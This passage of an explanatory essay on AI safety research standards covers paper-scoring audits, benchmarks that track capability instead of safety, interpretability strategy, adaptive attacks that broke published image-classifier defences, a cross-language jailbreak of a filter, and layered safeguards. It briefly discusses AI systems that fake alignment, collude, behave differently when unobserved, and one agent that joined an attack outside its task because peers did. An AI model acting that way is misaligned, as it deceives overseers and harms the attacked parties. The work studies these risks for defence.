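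The shuttle's designers had decided in advance that hot gas should not reach the O-rings, so an outsider could compare NASA's later practice with that requirement. Many AI safety claims have no such requirement behind them, and if a company never recorded its original standard, nobody can measure how far it has drifted from it.

### What safety papers report

In Navaie's pilot, nine of ten alignment papers discussed remaining risks, and none cited an independent check. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, all of them papers on red-teaming or robustness, where attacking a system is the subject of the research. None of the six papers on training from human feedback or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) reported such results. Only one paper in ten met his test for openness, and only one met his test for complete reporting.

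Navaie also scored eight influential papers, published between 2017 and 2023, from 0 to 2 on each of his principles. All eight scored 0 for full reporting, which includes publishing failures, and 0 for keeping a structured record of what was uncertain. For independent verification, three of the four groups of papers averaged between 0.75 and 1, and only the red-teaming papers scored 0. These figures don't support his claim that independent verification was near zero in every group.

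None of this shows that standards have fallen, because nobody has scored a comparable set of older papers in the same way. Standards may have been this low all along. Navaie is preparing a study in which two readers will assess at least 30 papers, which should give a firmer baseline for later comparisons.

His code would set some requirements before researchers know their results. They would publish their plans in advance, release code and data where that is safe, report failures, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. For serious safety claims, they would also keep an updated list of what they don't know. A committee with outside members could allow them to withhold dangerous material, but it would have to record its reasons and when it will review the decision.

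Vaughan found that NASA's staff followed their procedures and their standards still slipped, which is a problem for any code. Navaie expects some laboratories to fill in the forms and change nothing else. He would therefore audit papers at random and choose by lottery which major claims an outside team must check, so that no laboratory could keep its weakest claim from being checked. A public record of corrections would make known faults harder to ignore.

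If only one company adopted the code, it would also work more slowly than its rivals. Navaie suggests that conferences require papers to follow the code, and that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for people trying to refute important claims. He presents the code as an unvalidated proposal, because nobody knows whether papers that follow it hold up better.

### Scores that improve without safety work

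A field that can't make much progress on a hard problem may come to prefer measures that go up anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks are such measures. They define "safetywashing" as presenting a general improvement in an AI's abilities as an advance in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine these into a single capability score for each model. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared each safety ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the rankings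 are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
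| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, students' maths scores on the two main American university entrance tests have a correlation of about 82 per cent, and those tests are meant to measure much the same thing. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. The table includes QuALITY because researchers use it to study how people might supervise AIs that know more than they do, but the score mostly reflects how well a model reads.

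The creators of a benchmark cannot prevent this by explaining the benchmark's limits. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a second set of questions in which the text gives enough information to determine the answer. BBQ's creators included these questions as a comparison, and scores on them have a 77 per cent correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on them as a measure of safety.

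They also show how the choice of formula can hide what is being measured. A model is calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent sure, and likewise at other levels of confidence. One popular measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a model gave and what happened, where lower is better. Suppose one model is right on 60 per cent of questions and always says it is 60 per cent sure. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Another model that is right on 95 per cent of questions but always says 85 per cent is badly calibrated, yet it gets a better score, 0.0575. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for a formula that measures only calibration error.

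A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A more competent model does cause fewer accidents, and the Brier score can be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model. The study also includes the caveat that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. The models it tested are now old, and their successors have had different safety training, so the figures are best read as history. The study's lasting contribution is its recommendation that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should also publish its correlation with capability.

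*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, was designed to measure honesty separately from knowledge. The researchers ask a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else and count the contradictions. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. A company can't improve its honesty score just by making its model bigger, so the score is less flattering but a better measure of safety research.

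### Google DeepMind changes its goal

In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team openly gave up its ambitious goal of reverse-engineering neural networks. Reverse-engineering a network means working out from its internal parts what calculations it performs.

One of the team's main tools was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes the activity inside a model as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. Researchers hope that each entry will match an idea people recognise, such as "French" or "an insult". In March 2025 the team published a test of whether this helped with the practical task of detecting users who wanted help with something harmful. Ordinary probes, the same sort of simple formula that EleutherAI had used, did better than detectors built from the autoencoder's entries, especially on prompts unlike those in training. The team cut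 back its basic research on autoencoders.

Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explained a broader change that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed with the progress that they and others had made on ambitious reverse engineering. Most existing methods struggled with what now mattered, such as large models that reason at length or act in complicated environments. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to study worrying behaviour directly.

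Some researchers have worried that it is easy to do interesting research that makes no real progress. To avoid this, they choose a task that stands in for the eventual goal and has a measurable result. For example, someone trains a model to have a hidden aim, and the researchers try to discover it. They start with the simplest method, such as reading the model's written reasoning or asking it questions, and use more elaborate tools only if that fails.

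Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding how a model works matters most when several explanations fit its behaviour equally well, such as when it might be honest or scheming. He compared this to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step, instead of printing a few values and guessing the rest.

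Gao also denied that the work had stalled. He and his colleagues had trained small language models with most of the internal connections removed and found compact circuits that do simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a program. This is real progress, but it is a long way from explaining a leading model. Models trained this way also need far more computing power to run than ordinary models of the same ability.

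ARC's human simulator shows what a lower standard could miss, because its answers look honest wherever people can check them. A full understanding of the network would expose the simulator, if anyone could achieve it. The pragmatic team could fairly reply that a method can't expose the simulator if nobody can apply it to a real model.

### A lowered standard or a lesson learned?

Feynman's appendix gives two clear examples of falling standards. American aviation regulators counted any crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. The shuttle's blades cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, although the original rule allowed an engine to run for only half as long as the test engines had survived. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had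 failed.

The regulators were themselves considering a rule that would allow for the time a crack takes to grow, but only after careful analysis, with well-tested materials and within the range of existing experience. Both changes would let a cracked blade keep running, but the regulators would have relaxed their rule because they had learned how cracks grow, while NASA relaxed its rule when its blades could not meet it. Feynman did not think anyone knew whether cracks in NASA's engines always grew slowly enough.

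It helps to check whether people have learned anything besides how hard the old requirement is to meet. DeepMind's team has, in part, because it compared autoencoders with probes on a specific job and the probes did better. That result is evidence against autoencoders only for that job. Disappointment with the rest of the field is weaker evidence, and close to what Yudkowsky meant by not seeing a way. Gao looked at much the same record and saw reasons to continue.

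It also matters whether people claim less when they lower their goal. NASA kept saying that the joint was safe. But Nanda wrote in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, and that developers should treat it as one safeguard among several. By the definitions used here, the team has exchanged an ambitious goal for an incomplete solution, but it hasn't lowered a standard that anyone was relying on, because it narrowed its claim openly.

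When a team puts a requirement aside, somebody still has to keep track of it. A developer who wants to trust a very capable AI needs a way to tell whether it is honest when people cannot check its answers. If interpretability won't provide one, the developer has to find another or rely on the AI less. In a few years, a company might point to a high score on finding aims that researchers had planted and argue that its new model has no hidden aims. That would lower the standard, even if every figure in the original papers was correct.

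People who have learned a lesson can usually say what would change their minds again. Here, that evidence might be a circuit like Gao's that explains how a large, ordinary model decides whether to tell the truth, or a hidden aim that probes and questioning miss but a fuller analysis finds. The team's own approach could produce the second kind of evidence if some of its test models are built to defeat the simple methods.

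## What happened when researchers published defences they had not tried hard to break?

None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent check of its main claim, so nobody knows how many of those claims would hold up under one. There is much better evidence about defences for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". Between 2017 and 2020, three teams of critics tried to break 32 published defences and succeeded, at least in part, against 30.

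### Changes too small to see

An attacker can often alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the new version. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

A much simplified classifier shows how this can happen. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Suppose the classifier gives each number a weight of +1 or −1, adds them all up, and answers "truck" if the total is above zero. A picture of a truck scores 20. An attacker who knows the weights can move every number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total. Each change is too small to notice, but together they lower the total by about 31, and the classifier stops answering "truck". If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes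 would cancel out and the total would typically move by about half a point. A developer who tests only with random noise is therefore unlikely to find the problem.

A real neural network is more complicated than a sum, so the attacker calculates its gradient, which shows which way to change each number in the picture to increase the network's error. The attacker changes the numbers slightly, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this perhaps hundreds of times. Developers use the same sort of calculation in training, but they change the network instead of the picture.

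No defence can stop an attacker who can replace the whole picture, so anyone who proposes a defence has to say what it should resist. Security researchers call this statement a threat model. It sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and so defines the claimed scope of the defence. A typical claim is that a classifier will still get 80 per cent of pictures right when the attacker knows exactly how it works and can change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 shades out of 256.

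Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, follow cryptographers in assuming that the attacker knows the whole design except for a small secret, such as a key, that the defender can easily replace. A defence evaluated without this assumption may work only until somebody learns how it works. Researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker studied a particular defence and designed the attack to break it.

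### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers answer correctly under attack had failed, so some researchers tried to detect altered pictures and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea. None withstood an attacker who knew how it worked, and five gave no extra protection.

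The original researchers had often relied on simple attacks that took no account of the detector. One detector, a second network that took its input from the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 per cent of pictures made with two such attacks. Carlini and Wagner then tried a stronger attack that was still not aimed at the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81 per cent of the altered pictures and also rejected 28 per cent of the ordinary ones. When they searched for changes that would fool both the classifier and the detector, they defeated the detector completely.

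Another detector, which seemed to have found a real difference between natural and altered pictures, was picking up faint marks that the usual attacks left in the border of the image. Researchers had tested it on handwritten digits, which sit in the middle of a small frame with an almost perfectly blank border. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border alone. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference in colour photographs, which have no blank border.

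The most successful detector randomly switched off parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. It caught 60 per cent of the pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They asked why the attack had failed, found that they had given it a poor formula to optimise, and wrote another. The new attack fooled the detector 98 per cent of the time. They still thought this detector was the best of the ten, because on colour photographs the attacker had to make changes about five times as large, though even these were too small to see.

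A failed attack is weak evidence for a defence unless the attacker can explain the failure. Carlini and Wagner recommended, among other things, using the strongest known attacks and testing on more than handwritten digits. They said that many of their recommendations might seem obvious, but that most of the papers they had examined followed none of them.

### Nine defences from one conference

The next year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper had argued that its defence resisted attackers with full knowledge of it. Athalye and colleagues left out defences that came with a mathematical proof. They broke six of the nine completely and one partly, and the claims for the other two held up.

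The seven broken methods had made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the adversarial examples. One of them, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to alter the image. Athalye and colleagues got round this by using a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient, and the real encoding for everything else.

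| Defence | What its authors had tried | Accuracy they reported under attack | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with training on adversarial examples | A gradient attack adapted to the encoding | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the picture from altered or borrowed patches | Attacks without access to the random choices | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | An attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns | 32.8% | 0% |
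| Moving the picture towards more typical ones | Attacks that did not run through the whole defence | 46% | 9% |

Xie and colleagues, who proposed the resizing defence, had considered an attack on a wider range of random patterns but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over many random patterns at each step.

The thermometer team's own results were enough to raise suspicion about its direct attack, without anyone running a new one. Images made to fool a different classifier reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, while the direct attack, which had full knowledge of the system, reduced it only to 80 per cent. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the direct attack had to be faulty.

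One of the two surviving methods was adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. A network trained this way classified 47 per cent of small colour pictures correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. The method's authors had run every check that Athalye and colleagues recommended for detecting a useless gradient. The other survivor was a variant whose authors claimed only 16 per cent accuracy, against changes about half that size, because they had tested it with a strong attack.

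Thermometer encoding also made adversarial training less effective. The two together scored 30 per cent, well below adversarial training alone, because the network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training.

### Better rules, and thirteen more defences

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues asked authors who had finished a defence to try as hard as possible to show that it didn't work. They quoted Feynman's advice to scientists that "you must not fool yourself", because people who have spent months on a defence easily believe in it.

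The guidelines also restrict critics. If a team claims its defence resists changes up to a certain size, a critic has to break it with changes no larger than that. A critic who uses a different kind of change may learn something useful about the defence's limits, but hasn't broken it, because the team never claimed it would resist that kind. Researchers can distinguish an incomplete solution from a flawed one almost mechanically here, because the claim includes a number.

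Testing later improved. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences had been tested against an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. Researchers also shared more code. In 2017, seven of the ten detectors had no public code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it, while every defence in the 2020 study had code that was public or available on request.

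Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and bypassed them all. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of the failure rate across the whole field. But they chose them before they knew whether the attacks would work, and reported every case. When they contacted the original authors, one team didn't reply and all the others agreed that the attacks worked.

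Almost all of these authors had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Many had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without working out how to change it for theirs. Others had stopped too soon. For one defence, which combined several networks, Tramèr and colleagues started from the authors' own testing code and improved the attack a little at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
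|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts at each picture | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| More attempts with that attack | 0% |

Most of the apparent protection disappeared when someone ran the same attack for long enough. The researchers had stopped it too early, whereas a motivated attacker would have kept going.

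Other mistakes were harder to spot. One defence blended each picture with several others at random before classifying it. The paper proposing it reported about 57 per cent accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 42.5 per cent for the same network without blending. That attack averaged the altered pictures from several runs against the randomness, but averaging failed attempts usually produces another failed attempt. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran the attack through the blending, with new random pictures at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9 per cent, so the blending had added almost no protection.

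Every attack in the study used tools that researchers already had. The researchers who built the defences could in principle have found the same flaws, so they lacked either the skill to attack or enough determination to succeed, though the study can't show which. Either way, the guidelines relied on the people with the most to lose from a successful attack to carry it out. In response, those researchers ran the right kind of test but often ran it badly.

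Shared test suites reduced authors' discretion over how to test their own defences. AutoAttack, released in 2020, runs four attacks with settings that authors don't have to choose, and RobustBench ranks published defences by how well they withstand it. These suites catch simple mistakes, such as running an attack for too few steps, and let readers compare defences fairly, but they cannot replace someone determined to break a defence. No single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence fails in a different way.

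Better testing also helped researchers more in exposing flawed defences than in building ones that worked. Six years after the guidelines, they still had not fully solved even the simplified problem of defending against small changes to pictures.

### A guarantee with a stated limit

A few researchers avoided the contest between attackers and defenders by proving a smaller claim. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works with any classifier. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common result is used as the label for the original picture.

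Let σ (sigma) be the typical amount of noise added to each number, and *p* the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer. Nobody can change the answer by altering the picture by less than

*R* = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share of the bell curve into a distance from its middle, measured in standard deviations. Ninety per cent of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.64.

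The guarantee works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and altering the picture only shifts the cloud. Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst case, a classifier that gives the most common answer to 90 per cent of the original cloud and to as little as possible of the shifted one. That classifier has a single straight boundary at right angles to the shift. If an attacker alters the picture by 0.5, even this classifier gives the same answer to 61 per cent of the copies, which is a majority. The share falls to half when the change reaches 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about how the network works inside. ARC's builder wanted this kind of argument for an honest reporter and never found one.

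Cohen and colleagues measure the size of a change by squaring the change in every number, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The attack on the simplified truck classifier changed 3,072 numbers by 0.01 each, which gives a size of 0.55, so the guarantee would cover it. If the attacker could change each number by 0.031, the size would be 1.7 and the guarantee would not apply. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every number by even 0.01 gives a size of 3.9.

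Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each size of change, they reported results for the amount of noise that worked best:

| Size of change covered | Correct, with a guarantee | Correct when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows guarantees against larger changes, but it also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. The guarantee is only that the answer won't change, and it may apply to a wrong answer, such as labelling a truck as a cat. The first column of percentages therefore counts only correct answers.

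Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates a cautious lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies. In the experiments, each guarantee had up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, and each ImageNet picture took nearly two minutes. If the votes are too close, the program gives no answer, and an attacker may be able to make that happen often. The method also does not protect against someone who tampers with the training data or sticks a large label on a road sign. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later attempts to cover other kinds of change with differently shaped noise, and mentions a series of negative results.

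Cohen and colleagues call a method "sound but incomplete" if it never certifies an unsafe picture but may fail to recognise a safe one. Randomised smoothing fits this description except for a small chance of sampling error. It is also incomplete in the wider sense used here, because it covers only one kind of change, up to a stated size. Its 49 per cent is lower than the 80 per cent claimed for thermometer encoding, but the two figures come from different pictures and different kinds of change. A cleverer attack cut the 80 per cent to 30 within months, whereas no attack within the stated limit can change an answer that randomised smoothing has correctly certified.

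Whether the guarantee is enough depends on the use. It might be valuable to a company that worries about tiny alterations to uploaded pictures, but a carmaker would still need protection against stickers, fog and unfamiliar signs.

### Language models have no obvious limit to state

A guarantee like this needs a measure of how far the attacker has changed the input, and nobody has a good one for chatbots. In the case of the English-only weapons filter, the Welsh request looks nothing like the English one but means the same thing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problem is harder to define, solve and test for language models than it was for image classifiers. People expect a chatbot never to give dangerous help, whatever anyone types, so developers cannot easily limit the guarantee to inputs near some harmless original.

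Successful attacks on chatbots are also harder to recognise. Anyone can check whether a classifier has called a truck a cat, but people may not know whether a chatbot's instructions for a weapon would work. Researchers therefore often ask another language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges exaggerate the danger by counting any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. Others can understate it. For example, if a developer's filter blocks 95 out of 100 harmful answers and the judge is a similar model that misses the same five, the filter gets a perfect score.

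Automated gradient-based searches find stronger attacks on image models than people do. Text is harder to search this way because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than programs do. Relying on people makes thorough adaptive testing slow and expensive, and developers mostly train their models to resist attacks they already know about. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a critic may be unable to repeat an earlier test on the same system.

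Some researchers see the same facts more hopefully, because they think the work looks harder now that the field has moved from artificial problems to real ones. They also note that a classifier must give the right answer for every picture, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard even to define what it would mean for a chatbot never to reveal it. They would like more research on narrow problems with exact definitions, so that people can tell when they have made progress. Defending classifiers against small changes to pictures was such a problem, and although a decade of work did not solve it, researchers could at least prove that a claimed defence had failed.

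Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models may generally be harder to attack, but report that most can still be made to produce harmful output. Better average behaviour can help ordinary users a great deal but do little to stop a determined attacker, who can keep trying until something works.

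## Can safeguards with known holes be good enough together?

A determined attacker needs only one way past a safeguard, so developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. A company might train its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, filter incoming requests, have a second model check the chatbot's answers, and pay people to review suspicious accounts. Engineers call this defence in depth. Each safeguard may have known holes, but the company hopes that no dangerous request will get past all of them. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and somebody has to decide how much of it to accept, as other industries have done for decades.

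### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft in the United States. Under its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the more harm a failure would do, the rarer it must be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
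| Major | Passengers in distress, possibly injured | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people badly hurt or killed | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The limit of one in a billion applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, so the risk for the whole aircraft is higher. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the figure to accident records. Faults in aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the aim was to have fewer than one. If about 100 different failures could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, each can cause no more than one accident in a billion flight hours.

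Manufacturers cannot fly an aircraft for billions of hours to measure such rare failures directly, so they measure how often each part fails and multiply the probabilities. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, either of which can move its controls, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can check that rate with a few hundred thousand hours of use. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both systems in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But suppose one failure in a thousand comes from a fire that destroys both systems. The aircraft then loses both about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the allowed rate of once in a billion hours.

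For this reason, the FAA makes manufacturers show that failures are independent. If they can't, it treats those failures as a single failure, and with few exceptions it doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Its list of possible common causes includes fires, lost power, a sensor that supplies several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. The space shuttle's O-rings could fail from a common cause, because pressure that opened the joint weakened the seal at both rings.

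Even for aircraft, the FAA doesn't accept a calculation alone as sufficient evidence. Data on how often parts fail are imprecise, so the agency will tolerate a result up to about three times the limit for catastrophic failures, and it expects engineers to use their judgement. For complex systems that depend on software, it also looks at how the manufacturer designed and checked them, because the usual methods of analysis may miss something.

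### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), expects employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in a case against the National Coal Board. An owner has to compare a risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse to act only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

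Suppose a guard rail would cost £15,000 and prevent injuries valued at £10,000. An employer following the ALARP rule would probably still have to install it, because £15,000 is not grossly more than £10,000. If the rail cost £1 million, the employer could refuse. Cost also counts for less as the risk grows, according to a court judgment that HSE quotes in its guidance.

An employer could follow this rule and still put people in great danger if no affordable measure would reduce a very large risk. British regulators therefore treat some risks as unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* refers to three regions of risk, one of them unacceptable, from an HSE document on nuclear power stations. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, HSE wrote the first version of that document in 1988 to move away from the idea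 that things are either safe or unsafe.

AI developers would need a similar upper limit on risk. A company that knows no reliable way to align a powerful system could honestly say it had taken every practicable precaution, even though the system might still be far too dangerous to release.

British operators of hazardous sites often have to present their argument in a written safety case. The writer starts with a claim about one system in one use, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains how its inspectors should judge whether the risks described in a safety case are as low as reasonably practicable.

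The company with the weapons filter might claim that releasing its chatbot will not significantly help anyone make a weapon. It could argue that the chatbot doesn't know enough, or that the filter keeps users from getting the information. If it relies on the filter, it has to show that the filter works in every language users can write in, that its test attackers were about as skilled as real ones, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter. The Welsh request would disprove the claim about languages, and a reader of the safety case could see which conclusions depended on that claim.

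A safety case makes a company's assumptions easier to challenge, but they can still be wrong. The company is arguing for its own product, so it has the same reason to stop looking for faults as the researchers who tested their own image defences. Safety cases work best when an outsider reviews them and has the power to reject them.

### Why AI has no such number

Navaie mentions the missing accident statistics, but it is also unclear what unit of use an AI limit should be measured against. Flight hours suit aircraft because passengers are exposed to the risk while they are in the air. For AI, the unit might be a conversation, a day's work by an agent, or the whole time a model is in use. If a company handles a billion conversations a day, a limit of one disaster per billion conversations allows a disaster every day.

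Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar point about scale and adds that a single failure could spread if a system can copy itself. He also argues that competition may favour systems that perform well over those that behave well. He therefore doubts that near-perfect alignment would be enough.

Großmann also collects mathematical results on how hard it is to check a system. In one, Agarwal (2026) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a simple neural network has a given alignment property for every possible input, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run any program, no method can always give the answer. These results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow problems with exact goals.

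Aircraft engineers can divide an aircraft into parts, measure how often each part fails, and multiply the failure rates, but a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates. Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that Großmann discusses, would instead calculate a system's risk from a mathematical model of the world. The result would be only as reliable as that model.

### Ten safeguards that may fail together

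*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how much protection developers get by combining alignment techniques. Dung and Mai think researchers used to look for one technique to solve the whole problem and now more often expect to use several. They compare the techniques to slices of Swiss cheese, because an accident happens only where the holes in every slice line up.

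How often that happens depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai work out the first three cases in this table, and the fourth lies between their extremes.

| Safeguards | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| One that fails 1% of the time | 1% |
| Ten that each fail 10% of the time, independently | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten that each fail 10% of the time, always together | 10% |
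| Ten that usually fail independently, 10% of the time each, but all fail under one condition that is present 2% of the time | about 2% |

In general, if a condition that defeats every safeguard is present with probability *c*, and otherwise each of *n* safeguards fails independently with probability *q*, the chance that all of them fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*n*

With *c* at 2 per cent, the second part adds almost nothing to the total. A developer could make every safeguard ten times more reliable in ordinary conditions, or add another ten with the same weakness, and the total would still be about 2 per cent. But adding one safeguard that failed half the time and was unaffected by the condition would cut the total to 1 per cent. Dung and Mai therefore recommend often prioritising a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even if it fails more often.

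Testing may not reveal the shared weakness. Suppose a developer runs the ten safeguards on 10,000 test cases and finds no sign that they fail together. This is good evidence about the conditions in those tests. But the safeguards might all fail when a model can tell that nobody is testing it, a condition that never occurred in the tests. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the risk is 1 in 10 billion.

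Safeguards are even less likely to fail independently when someone attacks them, because an attacker, unlike a fire or a worn pipe in a hydraulic system, looks for weaknesses they have in common. Carlini and Wagner, for example, searched for pictures that fooled both a classifier and its detector.

AI systems that are supposed to check one another may also fail together, especially if they are copies of the same model. Großmann quotes an agent that took part when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task, but continued because the task was "impossible" and it had "peers doing it". A company that counted on each agent to refuse independently would therefore have overestimated its protection.

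### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai next consider which alignment techniques share weaknesses. They call a condition a failure mode if a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under it. They chose seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and developers train it to get good ratings.
- **AI feedback:** another AI does the rating, using principles that people wrote.
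- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI, in the hope that the AI will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions, stating how uncertain it is, but has no goals of its own.
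- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.

They judged each technique against seven possible failure modes. A technique may cost more than developers will pay. It may stop working when AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps. A model may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or several AIs may collude. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other areas. Judging an answer may be about as hard as producing it. Finally, a model that behaves well in training may behave dangerously in new situations.

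In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Answers hard to judge | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
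| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to add to today's training, but all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have exactly the same weaknesses. A company that combines all three may therefore get little more protection than it would from one.

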